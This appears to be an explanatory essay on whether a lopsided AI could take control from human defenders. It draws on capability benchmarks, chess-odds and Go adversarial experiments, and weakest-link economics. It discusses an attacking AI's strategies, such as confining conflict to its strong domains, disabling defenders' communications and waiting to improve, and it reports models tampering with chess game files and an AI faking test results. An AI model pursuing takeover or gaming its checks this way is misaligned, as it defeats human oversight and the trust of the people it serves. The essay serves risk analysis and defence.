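# Who chooses the battlefield in a contest between a lopsided AI and human defenders

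## What is a lopsided AI, and what does it mean to choose the battlefield?

A lopsided AI is far above human level in some domains and near or below it in others. A domain is a kind of activity in which two sides can compete, such as computer networks, persuasion, law, finance or physical force. The idea comes up in discussions of whether an AI might try to take control from people, and whether it would succeed. If an AI were better than people at everything, the domain would hardly matter. But if it can break into almost any computer and can't repair a power line, its chances depend a good deal on whether the contest is decided by computers or by power lines.

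The AI that seeks control is the attacker. The defenders are the people and institutions that resist it, along with whatever AI tools they have. The battlefield is the domain, or set of domains, where the contest is decided, and either side may be able to influence that choice.

### Capability profiles

A capability profile records how well an AI performs in each domain. For a contest, it is useful to compare the AI's skills with the defenders'. If the attacking AI has skill $a_i$ in domain $i$ and the defenders have skill $d_i$, the attacker's lead in that domain is $a_i - d_i$. A lopsided attacker typically has a large lead in some domains and a small or negative one elsewhere.

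Nobody has measured a whole profile in these terms, but test results from late 2026 suggest how uneven current models are. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take several days, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4, the hardest part, has 43 problems. In September 2026 the model GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the test can measure little further improvement.

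Language models do less well at household chores. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times, kept its notes and code, and was then scored in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and the runner-up in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages in its way, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack. In the laundry task, no model finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

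The 98% and the 61% come from two releases, two months apart, though the later one is unlikely to have become much worse at mathematics. The percentages also aren't on a common scale. The contrast is still striking because specialists need days for the hardest mathematics, while almost any adult can put a shirt in a washing machine.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps the situation fixed and changes only the medium. It tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring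 out failures, so that rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the drop in performance from text to robot is good evidence that the models have a weakness in the physical world.

Skills differ within the digital world too. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics and 164 on the one for software engineering, where the rival Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Those gaps are small, but there is a larger one in office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that October in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had tried six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet do the jobs.

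Such scores don't directly measure strength in a conflict, because test-makers usually compare a model with a single unaided person, while an attacker would face many people with AI tools of their own. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival, points out that "human level" rises as people get better tools. An AI agent making pictures would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had image generators. So $d_i$ has to include the defenders' own AI. It also has to include their numbers. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace doubts that a mind somewhat smarter than one person could match that effort.

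Grace adds that power depends on much besides intelligence, including money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy, and an AI may be short of all of these. She notes that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them, though this is weak evidence about a hostile AI because elephants have never tried to rule gnats. Some domains also leave little room to excel. Nobody, however intelligent, can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and an attacker can't have an overwhelming lead in a domain like that.

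### Bostrom's superpowers

Much of the vocabulary for these questions comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In its sixth chapter, Bostrom argued that AIs might have very different skill profiles, and identified six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group post on the chapter, summarizes the uses of several of them. Intelligence amplification would let the AI improve its own mind, and strategizing would help it reach distant goals against opposition. It could use social manipulation to win human support or talk its way out of confinement, and hacking to steal hardware and money or take over infrastructure. Technology research could give it weapons. Bostrom's sixth superpower, economic productivity, would earn it money to buy influence and services.

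These are separate skills, so an AI could have one or two without the rest. But Bostrom thought that some of them could produce others. For example, an AI good enough at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked. In the discussion under the *Superintelligence 8* post, one participant suggested that a very persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it, and that one good at hacking could steal money to pay for such help. If an AI can use one skill to gain others quickly and easily, its lopsided profile is a poor guide to what it can do a year later.

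Bostrom's other term, "decisive strategic advantage", means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. Because the definition concerns the overall position, the holder can be behind in some domains, as long as nobody else can use those domains to stop it. The main dispute is whether a lopsided AI could ever be in that position.

### Best skill or worst skill

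On one view, the contest depends on the attacker's best skill, because the attacker chooses when and how to act. It can prepare in secret until it is ready and avoid any domain where it is weak. The defenders have to guard everything, without knowing where an attack will come or whether one will come at all. If the attacker has a single overwhelming skill and finds one opening for it, its weaknesses may never matter. Another participant in the 2014 discussion worried about an AI that was superhuman only at finance or war. If it worked inside an accepted institution, such as a hedge fund or a national military, people who hoped to outwit something so narrow might fail to stop it until it had caused enough disruption to extend its control to everything else.

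The opposite view is that the attacker's worst skill matters most, because the defenders don't have to fight where the AI chose to. People who are losing a fight over computer networks can unplug machines, freeze bank accounts, arrest the AI's human helpers or cut the power to a data centre. To win, the AI has to overcome all of these, and the defenders will look for the one it handles worst.

On the best-skill view, the outcome depends on the attacker's largest lead, $\max_i (a_i - d_i)$, and on the worst-skill view it depends on the smallest, $\min_i (a_i - d_i)$. Economists study similar rules under the names "best-shot" and "weakest-link". For example, an attacker might have a lead of $+5$ in computer networks, $+1$ in persuasion and $-4$ in physical force. If it can confine the contest to networks, it fights with an advantage of 5. If the defenders can move the contest to physical force,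 it fights with a deficit of 4. These numbers and their units are invented, and nobody knows how to weigh a real lead in hacking against a real deficit in physical force.

The best-skill view assumes that a win in the chosen domain carries over into the others. Stolen passwords, for example, are of little use to an attacker unless it can use them to do something that the defenders can't undo by changing the passwords. The worst-skill view assumes that the defenders will notice the attack, agree on a response and still be able to carry it out. An attacker that is very good with computers might disable the defenders' communications before anybody can order a response. The disagreement is therefore largely about two factual questions: how far success in one domain carries over to the next, and how much the defenders can still do after the first attack.

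### Three meanings of "choosing the battlefield"

Some of the disagreement is verbal, because people can mean different things by "choosing the battlefield". One meaning is choosing where the first strike happens. The attacker usually makes this choice, and the best-skill view is most convincing in this sense. But if the defenders discover the AI's plans early and shut it down, they have struck first, in a domain they chose.

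Choosing where to reply is a different power, and it belongs mainly to the defenders. Its value depends on what they have prepared. A government can't run its power grid by hand during a cyberattack if nobody kept the manual controls or trained the staff, and police need legal authority before they can seize a building full of servers. The attacker can also answer the reply, so both sides keep making this choice for as long as the conflict lasts.

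Each side also chooses what counts as winning. An AI that only aims to keep a copy of itself running somewhere needs some hidden computers and a way to pay for them, while an AI that aims to govern needs power stations, factories and the obedience of many people. The more modest aim exposes far fewer of its weaknesses. An attacker strong in computer networks can extort a lot by threatening a month without the internet if the defenders would regard that as a defeat. The threat loses much of its force if they have decided in advance that they can live through such a month, even though the attacker is just as skilled.

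### Seizing power and keeping it

The answer may also differ between the first strike and the period after it. A first strike is short and rewards speed, and the attacker can choose its timing and confine it to one domain. Grace expected that agentic AI systems (ones that pursue goals on their own) might keep a substantial advantage over people with AI tools in reacting to fast-changing strategic situations, but that the gap could be small on large, important, one-off tasks. She was writing in 2022 and thinking mostly of ordinary work. If her guess also holds for conflict, the attacker has the advantage in the first hours and the defenders have it in a struggle that lasts for years.

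Keeping power takes a long time and involves many domains. An AI in control of a country would need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and it would have to deal with kinds of resistance it hadn't planned for. Sooner or later it would need skills it is weak in. If its hands were no better than those in the simulated laundry test, it would depend on people to maintain its data centres, and people can refuse, go slow or sabotage the work. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that specialized robots already manufacture goods and patrol battlefields, so the AI might be able to use robots instead, but they need maintenance too.

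A lopsided AI could succeed in its first strike and then lose what it had gained. But the strike might also damage the defenders' ability to organize so badly that no serious resistance follows, giving the AI time to work on its weaknesses. In Bostrom's terms, a successful surprise attack gives the attacker a decisive strategic advantage only if it can also keep what it gained.

### Profiles change

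The weak skills in a profile may not stay weak. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026, and OpenAI's demonstrations included three-dimensional models of a house and a car transmission. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how, the following week, an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five tries, the results were remarkably good. Williams links the skill to a jump in spatial reasoning. Because Astra is a general-purpose model, a gain in one domain brought an unexpected gain in another. Mantell and Stewart report a similar change. Within six months, the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

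Any protection defenders get from an AI's weak spots may be temporary. The AI would no longer depend on people once it could keep the power stations and data centres running, by itself or through other machines, and that wouldn't require superhuman skill at physical work. Defenders also improve, partly because they use the same technology, so the AI's lead in a given domain can shrink even as its abilities grow.

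An AI attacker whose weak skills are improving has a reason to wait, so defenders who know this have a reason to force a confrontation early. But waiting is also risky for the attacker, because its developers may discover its intentions or replace it with a newer model that has different aims.

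## What does chess show about fighting a more skilled opponent?

People who expect humanity to lose a conflict with a much smarter AI often compare it to chess. An amateur who plays a grandmaster can be almost certain that he will lose, even though he can't predict the moves that will beat him, since anyone who could would be a grandmaster too. The pseudonymous blogger titotal reports in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023) that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used the comparison to argue that there is no point in working through the details of such a fight. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* that superhuman AI would kill everybody. In an online supplement to the book, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they make the comparison with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, whose victory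 is easy to predict even though its moves are not. They expect that the smarter an AI acting in the real world is, the harder it will be to foresee what it will do and the easier it will be to foresee that it will get what it wants.

This is a fair answer to anyone who refuses to worry about AI until somebody describes exactly how it would win. In the comparison, the attacking AI is the stronger chess player and the human defenders are the weaker one. But the prediction about Stockfish applies to ordinary games, in which both sides start with the same pieces and can only move them. A lopsided AI might enter a conflict with gaps in its skill and far fewer resources than its opponents, and either side might do something that the rules of a game would forbid.

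### Extra pieces against extra skill

Chess players have long made unequal games interesting by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. By the usual rough count, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one, so each side normally starts with 39 points besides the king.

titotal tried this against Stockfish 14. Chess ratings use the Elo system, which converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, counting a draw as half a win. A player rated $R$ who faces an opponent rated $S$ should score, on average,

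$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S-R)/400}}.$$

A player rated 200 points below an opponent should score about 24%, and one rated 400 points below should score about 9%. The blogger titotal was rated roughly 1100 and Stockfish roughly 3549, which gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an ordinary game.

With an extra queen, titotal lost only one game out of ten. titotal kept every piece protected, avoided complicated tactics and traded pieces at every opportunity. titotal started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a 30% lead. Once both sides have traded off their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, a 50% lead, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

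titotal did much worse with smaller handicaps. With two extra bishops, titotal lost, won, lost and won, so the reported win rate of about half comes from only four games. With an extra rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and played about 30 more before winning one, a win rate of around 2%. A rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops, but titotal explains the poor results by noting that it sits in a corner until late in the game, so the two sides effectively have equal forces in the opening. By the time the rook could come into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. Armies that take months to mobilize may be of similarly little use against a fast attacker.

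Extra material is also worth more to players who know how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight makes up for about a thousand rating points when the weaker player is near the level of an international master (the title below grandmaster), and for about 600 when Kaufman, at 2400, played students rated around 1800. He thought it might be worth 50 between average eight-year-olds. If conflict is similar, a government with a large army and no plan for using it against an AI has less of an advantage than the army's size suggests.

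titotal concluded that skill can't overcome every shortage of resources, and that an argument which predicts certain defeat for the less intelligent side would also predict, wrongly, that Stockfish wins at queen odds. The essay is careful about how far this goes. Nobody knows what would count as a queen in a real conflict, and titotal thinks that secrecy, new technology, betrayal and the sheer number of possible strategies would all help the smarter side. On the other hand, the difference in resources could be far larger than any in chess. An AI that people caught early might face the world's combined militaries while still depending on people for electricity.

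### An engine that knows its opponent is weak

Many critics replied that titotal had chosen the wrong opponent. Stockfish picks moves as though the other side will answer perfectly, and its developers have tuned it on ordinary games. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so it has little basis for preferring moves that would confuse a human. A strong human giving odds to a weak player would avoid trades, complicate the game and lay traps.

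*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference. In the long run, no strategy can beat a player who chooses each option at random a third of the time, but that player gains nothing extra against an opponent who always plays rock. To take advantage of that habit, the player has to play paper more often, which another opponent could exploit. Stockfish's approach is close to the random player's, in that it is very hard to exploit but does little to exploit its opponents.

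The program in that title, Leela Chess Zero, is an open-source chess engine whose developers set out to make it good at giving odds. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes Leela choose moves as if its opponent were weaker than itself. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, volunteers began training neural networks for particular handicaps about a year later, and these were much stronger than contempt alone. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, an early progress report, put the new queen-odds bot at roughly 1800 in rapid games on the chess site Lichess. By December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a human needed to be close to international master strength to break even with the bot in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. The improvement is clearly large,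 although the two figures come from different time limits and rating scales.

An 1100-rated player would be very unlikely to win nine games out of ten against that bot, so titotal's results partly reflected Stockfish's design. Reviewers later wrote under *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a cross-post of the essay, that Leela had severely undermined the essay's main finding. One reviewer tried to work out whether Stockfish did badly because games without a queen were unfamiliar to it or because it wasn't designed to exploit human mistakes. Leela's history doesn't settle this, since its specially trained networks address both problems.

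titotal's more general claim survives, because a king alone still loses to almost anyone. But nobody can read a safe margin off a test against an AI that was built for something else. The people who played Stockfish at queen odds in 2023 had good evidence that a queen was enough, and a change in the engine's training made that evidence worthless without returning a single piece to the board.

Even the world's best players now struggle at smaller handicaps. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, describes three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world. Nakamura drew a match at queen odds in bullet, which is faster than blitz. In blitz he lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook, although he had the first move in eight of the 14 rook games. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

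### Time to think

Fast games favour a computer, so the tournament in Jerusalem on November 29, 2025 is a better test. Nineteen strong players played Leela at a chess club at classical speed, with 90 minutes each and an extra 30 seconds per move. Prize money gave them a reason to try, and the supervised setting ruled out cheating. Leela ran on a home computer and played quickly, with up to 12 games going at once.

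In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, and the strongest was an international master rated 2463. The organizers scored the humans' moves with Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares them with Stockfish's. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. The 97% figure isn't a firm threshold, because it is based on only five wins and accurate moves are easier to find once a position has become simple. Still, most of the humans' defeats didn't come from obvious blunders. Leela kept the game complicated and gradually reduced its disadvantage until a serious mistake by its opponent brought it level or nearly so. After that, small errors were usually enough for Leela to win.

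Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, had described the same difficulty in a Conversations with Tyler interview, *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*. He said that a player facing a machine can make 45 good moves and four great ones and still lose a deserved victory because the fiftieth is inaccurate.

The Jerusalem report compares these results with earlier blitz games, also at rook odds, against grandmasters from the world's top 50. A performance rating is the rating at which a player would be expected to get roughly the results they got. Leela's 71% score in Jerusalem, for example, is what one would expect from a player about 155 points stronger than the field.

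| Opponents at rook odds | Time per player | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| All players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |
| Titled players in Jerusalem, rated 2150 or more | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 9, 5, 3 | 2417 |

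The gap between blitz and classical play is almost 600 points. By Kaufman's older estimate, that is about what a knight was worth to a student rated 1800. Leela played at blitz speed in both settings, so only the humans got extra time.

Some of the gap probably comes from differences between the two sets of opponents rather than from the time they had. Many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers or in their early twenties, and young players are often better than their ratings, which would make Leela's result look worse than it was. Leela's performance rating also tends to be lower against weaker players, because Leela plays as though its opponent is good enough to score half the points. It therefore often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players take while stronger ones play on. Among titled players alone, the gap is about 490 points. A proper test would have the same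 people play at both speeds. The whole difference probably wouldn't disappear, though, since players find more of Leela's traps when they have time to look for them.

For a conflict with an AI, this suggests that the value of the defenders' resources depends on how quickly they have to decide how to use them. An attacker that forces decisions within minutes reduces the defenders' advantage, even if it doesn't destroy anything. Speed of this kind, which soldiers call tempo, probably matters more in a real conflict than in chess, where the players take turns and Leela has to wait for its opponent however fast it can calculate. A real attacker could act again while the defenders were still deciding how to respond.

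The two sides also compete over what kind of game to play. titotal won at queen odds by trading pieces, and the humans who won in Jerusalem simplified into winning endgames, in which few pieces remain. Leela plays to keep pieces on the board and the position messy. Extra material matters more in a simple endgame and calculation matters more in a messy middlegame, so each side steers toward the game that favors it. This is a form of choosing the battlefield within a single domain. At rook odds in Jerusalem, the more skilled side usually got the kind of game that favored it.

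### Can the weaker player use a blind spot?

Stockfish also misjudges some positions that a beginner can understand. In a fortress, for example, the side with less material arranges its pieces and pawns so that the other side can't break through. White might have extra rooks, but if a locked chain of pawns keeps them out, Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. A player can claim the draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Stockfish can rate such a position as clearly winning for White until its search comes close to that limit, and Leela does no better.

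The weakness has lasted because it rarely affects the program's results. Stockfish's developers accept a change only after testing it in games between versions of the program, and the benefit of recognizing fortresses hasn't been large enough to justify the added complexity. These tests mostly show how often such positions come up when nobody is trying to reach them.

A fortress lets the weaker side draw a game but not win it. That limit may matter less outside chess. People who want to stop an AI from taking control would often be content with a stalemate, provided they could maintain it and the AI didn't use the time to get stronger.

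Reaching the fortress is the harder part, and it takes skill that knowing about the engine's blind spot doesn't provide. Players who want to thwart an engine commonly close the position with pawns and trade pieces, but a much stronger opponent wins most games before they can do so.

Kasparov suggested that a person could use one chess engine to exploit another's weakness. In Wired's *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020), he discussed AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. He said that someone who knows of an inaccuracy in AlphaZero's judgment should try to get their own engine to a position where that inaccuracy leads to mistakes. The engine has to play well enough to keep the game alive until then. In an earlier interview by Holodny (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interplay Between Machine Learning and Humans*, he said that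 the areas where machines are vulnerable are narrow, but that a human with a machine would still beat the most powerful machine.

The evidence for that claim comes mostly from an earlier period. Teams of humans and engines consistently beat engines playing alone in tournaments of the 1990s and 2000s, according to a footnote in Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They knew of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, and supposed that the human players had become superfluous. If so, an engine can improve until human advice about its weaknesses adds little in normal play, even though some of those weaknesses remain.

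The board game Go provides much better evidence for the value of blind spots. Two players place black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far above human level. Although the researchers called this an attack, the attacking program corresponds to the human defenders here because it was the weaker player.

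Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. Its best-known method was to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the program's stones, then slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Human experts could learn the method, and one of the researchers, a strong amateur named Kellin Pelrine, used it in 2023 to win 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

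Fixing the problem was harder than finding it. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. They trained KataGo on positions that contained the trick, put it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replaced the type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. These experiments used specialized Go programs from several years ago, so they can't show how many such gaps a general model of 2026 has. They do show that a program can be far above human level on average and still lose regularly to an opponent that a casual player could beat.

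KataGo was easier to steer than Stockfish because it rated the ring as good and built it without being forced to. A player who knows about a weakness avoids it, and an AI that is aware of its clumsiness with physical objects would try to keep a conflict away from them. But a player's own judgment gives no warning of a blind spot. When an AI has one, a weaker opponent may not need much control over the course of the contest, only a position that the AI will enter on its own.

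But somebody has to find the blind spot first. The researchers who attacked KataGo had a copy of the program, which didn't learn between games, and they could play against it as often as they liked. Defenders might also have a copy if the attacking AI had escaped from a company that kept one, so they would have reason to search for its weaknesses before any conflict. During the conflict they might get only one try. The AI could also run the same kind of search for blind spots in people. In the 2017 interview, Kasparov admitted that people have them too, saying that human players don't look at moves that give up a queen for nothing, while machines look at everything.

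### Leaving the board

All of this evidence comes from contests in which both sides followed the rules. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman think this is the main flaw in the chess analogy. In a real conflict, people would use every tool they had, including AI, so a human alone against a machine is the wrong comparison.

They distinguish AI systems by how far ahead their goals reach. Winning a game of chess, designing a bridge or writing a program to a specification is a short-term goal, because others can judge the product on its own merits. Running a company for a decade is a long-term goal, and so is taking over the world. They assume, for the sake of argument, that AIs with long-term goals will exist and will be far better than people in many fields. The contest is then between such an AI and people helped by AIs with short-term goals. For example, they imagine a firm with a human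 chief executive and AI engineers competing with a firm run entirely by AI. They argue that people would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were much more powerful, in several key domains, than any AIs without them, not merely if a powerful AI with long-term goals existed.

Barak and Edelman doubt this because they think skill helps less the further ahead one has to plan. They compare planning to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated forecast is much better than a simple rule for the next few days, but the advantage shrinks for later dates, and eventually the best model does no better than the historical average. They think companies and countries are similar, since the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict. If so, an AI would be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

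Barak and Edelman support this with data on Swedish men's scores on military service tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, mayors about 0.6 and doctors about 1.2. If fast processing of information were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the average.

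This is probably the weakest part of the argument. Companies choose executives for experience, contacts and ambition as well as intelligence, and a test taken in youth measures only some of what makes someone good at planning. More importantly, the data cover only the range of human ability, so they can't show what would happen if one side were far outside it.

The comparison with the weather also has a problem, which chess illustrates. Stockfish can win by making its position a little better with each move, whatever the opponent does, without foreseeing the final position. An AI could similarly plan for the long term without predicting much, by gathering money, computers and new technology, which are useful in nearly any future. Barak and Edelman could answer that people can follow this simple strategy too. They can, but the contest would then depend on who gathers these things faster, which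 is a matter of many short-term tasks, the kind at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to be best.

A reader commented under Barak and Edelman's essay that an AI has to find only one strategy that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. This is the best-skill view again. The objection is strong if the one strategy works against everything the defenders can do in reply. But if they can stop it halfway by shutting off the electricity, the AI needs a second strategy to deal with that.

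If people need AI to contain a hostile AI, and the same training methods produced both, the helpers may fail when they are most needed or even join it. They may also be hard to instruct. For example, an order to prevent hacking leaves open what counts as hacking, and the attacker will look for something that the helpers' definition misses.

An AI's goals also won't necessarily stay short-term. Suppose a company discovers that its programming AI faked some test results weeks earlier, and trains it not to do so again. The AI might learn to be honest, or it might learn to avoid only the kind of cheating that people find out about later, which requires thinking weeks ahead. In the second case, the company has given the AI longer-term goals while trying to correct its short-term ones.

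Some of the essay's premises have aged badly since 2022. At that time reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful actions, had worked well in games but had "very limited success" in most other settings, as Barak and Edelman put it. They also gave a mathematical reason why it should be difficult for long tasks. If each step has a probability $p$ of leading to a dead end, the chance of completing $H$ steps and earning the reward is

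$$(1-p)^H.$$

With $p = 1\%$, an AI completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time, so on the longer task it would almost never get a reward to learn from. The formula is right, but $p$ can fall. An AI that starts with a dead-end rate of 0.1% completes the 1,000-step task about 37% of the time. Language models that have already learned a lot from text start in a much better position than an untrained program. By late 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

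That doesn't refute the central claim. A day of programming is still short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition, because somebody can test the program when it is finished. The claim is about plans that unfold over years while people try to stop them, and the leading models of 2026 haven't existed long enough to carry one out. But the expectation that AI's usefulness will stay limited to short, well-defined tasks has weakened. Companies have an obvious reason to give their agents longer tasks, and developers are working to remove the weakness in long-term planning that a defender might count on.

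AIs can also move a contest away from chess. Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models, told to win against a strong chess program, tampered with the game's computer files instead. The models were weaker at chess, but the program had no defence against changes to the files.

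## When does the strongest capability decide an outcome, and when the weakest?

Kasparov complained that one inaccurate move can waste 49 good ones. In a task like that, the worst performance decides the result. In other tasks, the best performance decides it, or all the performances add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave these cases their usual names in a 1983 paper about public goods, such as flood protection, which everyone in a community shares no matter who paid for them.

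### Hirshleifer's three rules

Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each resident builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island. A resident who builds higher than the lowest dike gains nothing from the extra height.

Let $x_i$ be the contribution of person $i$ and $X$ the protection that the community gets. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original paper, writes the weakest-link rule as

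$$X = \min_i x_i.$$

Ordinary pooled goods follow the summation rule,

$$X = \sum_i x_i,$$

and where one success is enough, the best-shot rule applies:

$$X = \max_i x_i.$$

The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, illustrates summation with cuts in greenhouse gases and best-shot with defence against asteroids. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions has the same effect whoever does it. If several countries fire rockets at an asteroid, one good hit saves everybody, even if the other rockets miss. If three people contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, the community gets 2 under the weakest-link rule, 16 under summation and 9 under best-shot.

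Many real cases fall in between. Hirshleifer handled some of them by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. If every weight is 1, the result is the sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the result is the minimum. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 produce 6.75. The stronger contributors help, but they can't fully make up for the weakest.

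Hirshleifer mainly wanted to know when people free-ride, meaning they leave the work to others. On Anarchia, a resident who skimps on the dike floods their own house too, so they gain little by it. Under the best-shot rule, everyone can hope that somebody else will fire the rocket. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in games where players moved in turn and found strong support for them.

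The island is a weaker example of the weakest-link rule than it looks. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, points out that a worried resident could build a wall around their own land, so that a neighbour's low dike no longer matters. Suppose the island is a square and two people own half each. Each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square, and the boundary between the properties adds a third, so enclosing one half takes 50% more wall than protecting its coast alone. Operators of computer networks similarly divide a network into sections so that an intruder in one can't reach the rest. Defenders can therefore sometimes escape the weakest-link rule by building extra barriers before an attack.

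### One bad part in a long chain

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, looked at work that consists of many tasks, where a mistake in any of them can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Kremer's formula for a firm's expected output is

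$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, and $q_i$ is the average share of the product's full value that remains after a worker has done task $i$. A worker with $q_i = 0.95$ might do the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%. Capital is $k$, $\alpha$ is how much capital adds, and $B$ is the output per worker when nobody makes a mistake.

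For a lopsided AI, the product of the $q_i$ matters most. An AI with ten skills at 0.99 keeps about 90% of the value. If one of those skills drops to 0.3, the AI keeps about 27%. Raising that skill from 0.3 to 0.4 would then add nine percentage points, while perfecting one of the strong skills would add about 0.3. Kremer uses the same arithmetic to explain why firms with excellent staff in most jobs will pay the most for an excellent person in the last one. Such an AI would have a strong reason to hire people for whatever it does badly.

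The formula also differs from Hirshleifer's minimum. Ten skills at 0.95 have a minimum of 0.95, but their product is only about 0.60, so a long plan can fail often even when no step is especially weak.

Kremer assumes that numbers can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one. Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, argues that an economy also contains "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers equal one excellent worker. The distinction matters for an AI because it can run many copies of itself. A thousand copies can read a thousand times as many stolen emails. But if one copy can't work out how to repair a transformer, a thousand probably can't either, unless they can keep trying until one succeeds.

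Some work proceeds in stages, and workers can throw away a spoiled item before anyone does more work on it. In Kremer's example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands. The best worker belongs at the end because a late mistake ruins the most work. A lopsided AI trying to take control might have its skills in the opposite order, being best at the early job of breaking into computers and worst at the later job of keeping power stations running.

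### Who sets the level of security?

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems that several people have to keep secure. He compares these systems to a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined effort of its builders. If the wall's height varies, the city's safety may depend on the lowest point, and if the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest one matters.

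In the model, two people put in efforts $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the system works with probability $P(F(x_1,x_2))$, where $F$ is the sum, the minimum or the maximum. Person $i$ gains $v_i$ if the system works and pays $c_i$ for each unit of effort, so their expected payoff is

$$P(F(x_1,x_2))\,v_i - c_i x_i.$$

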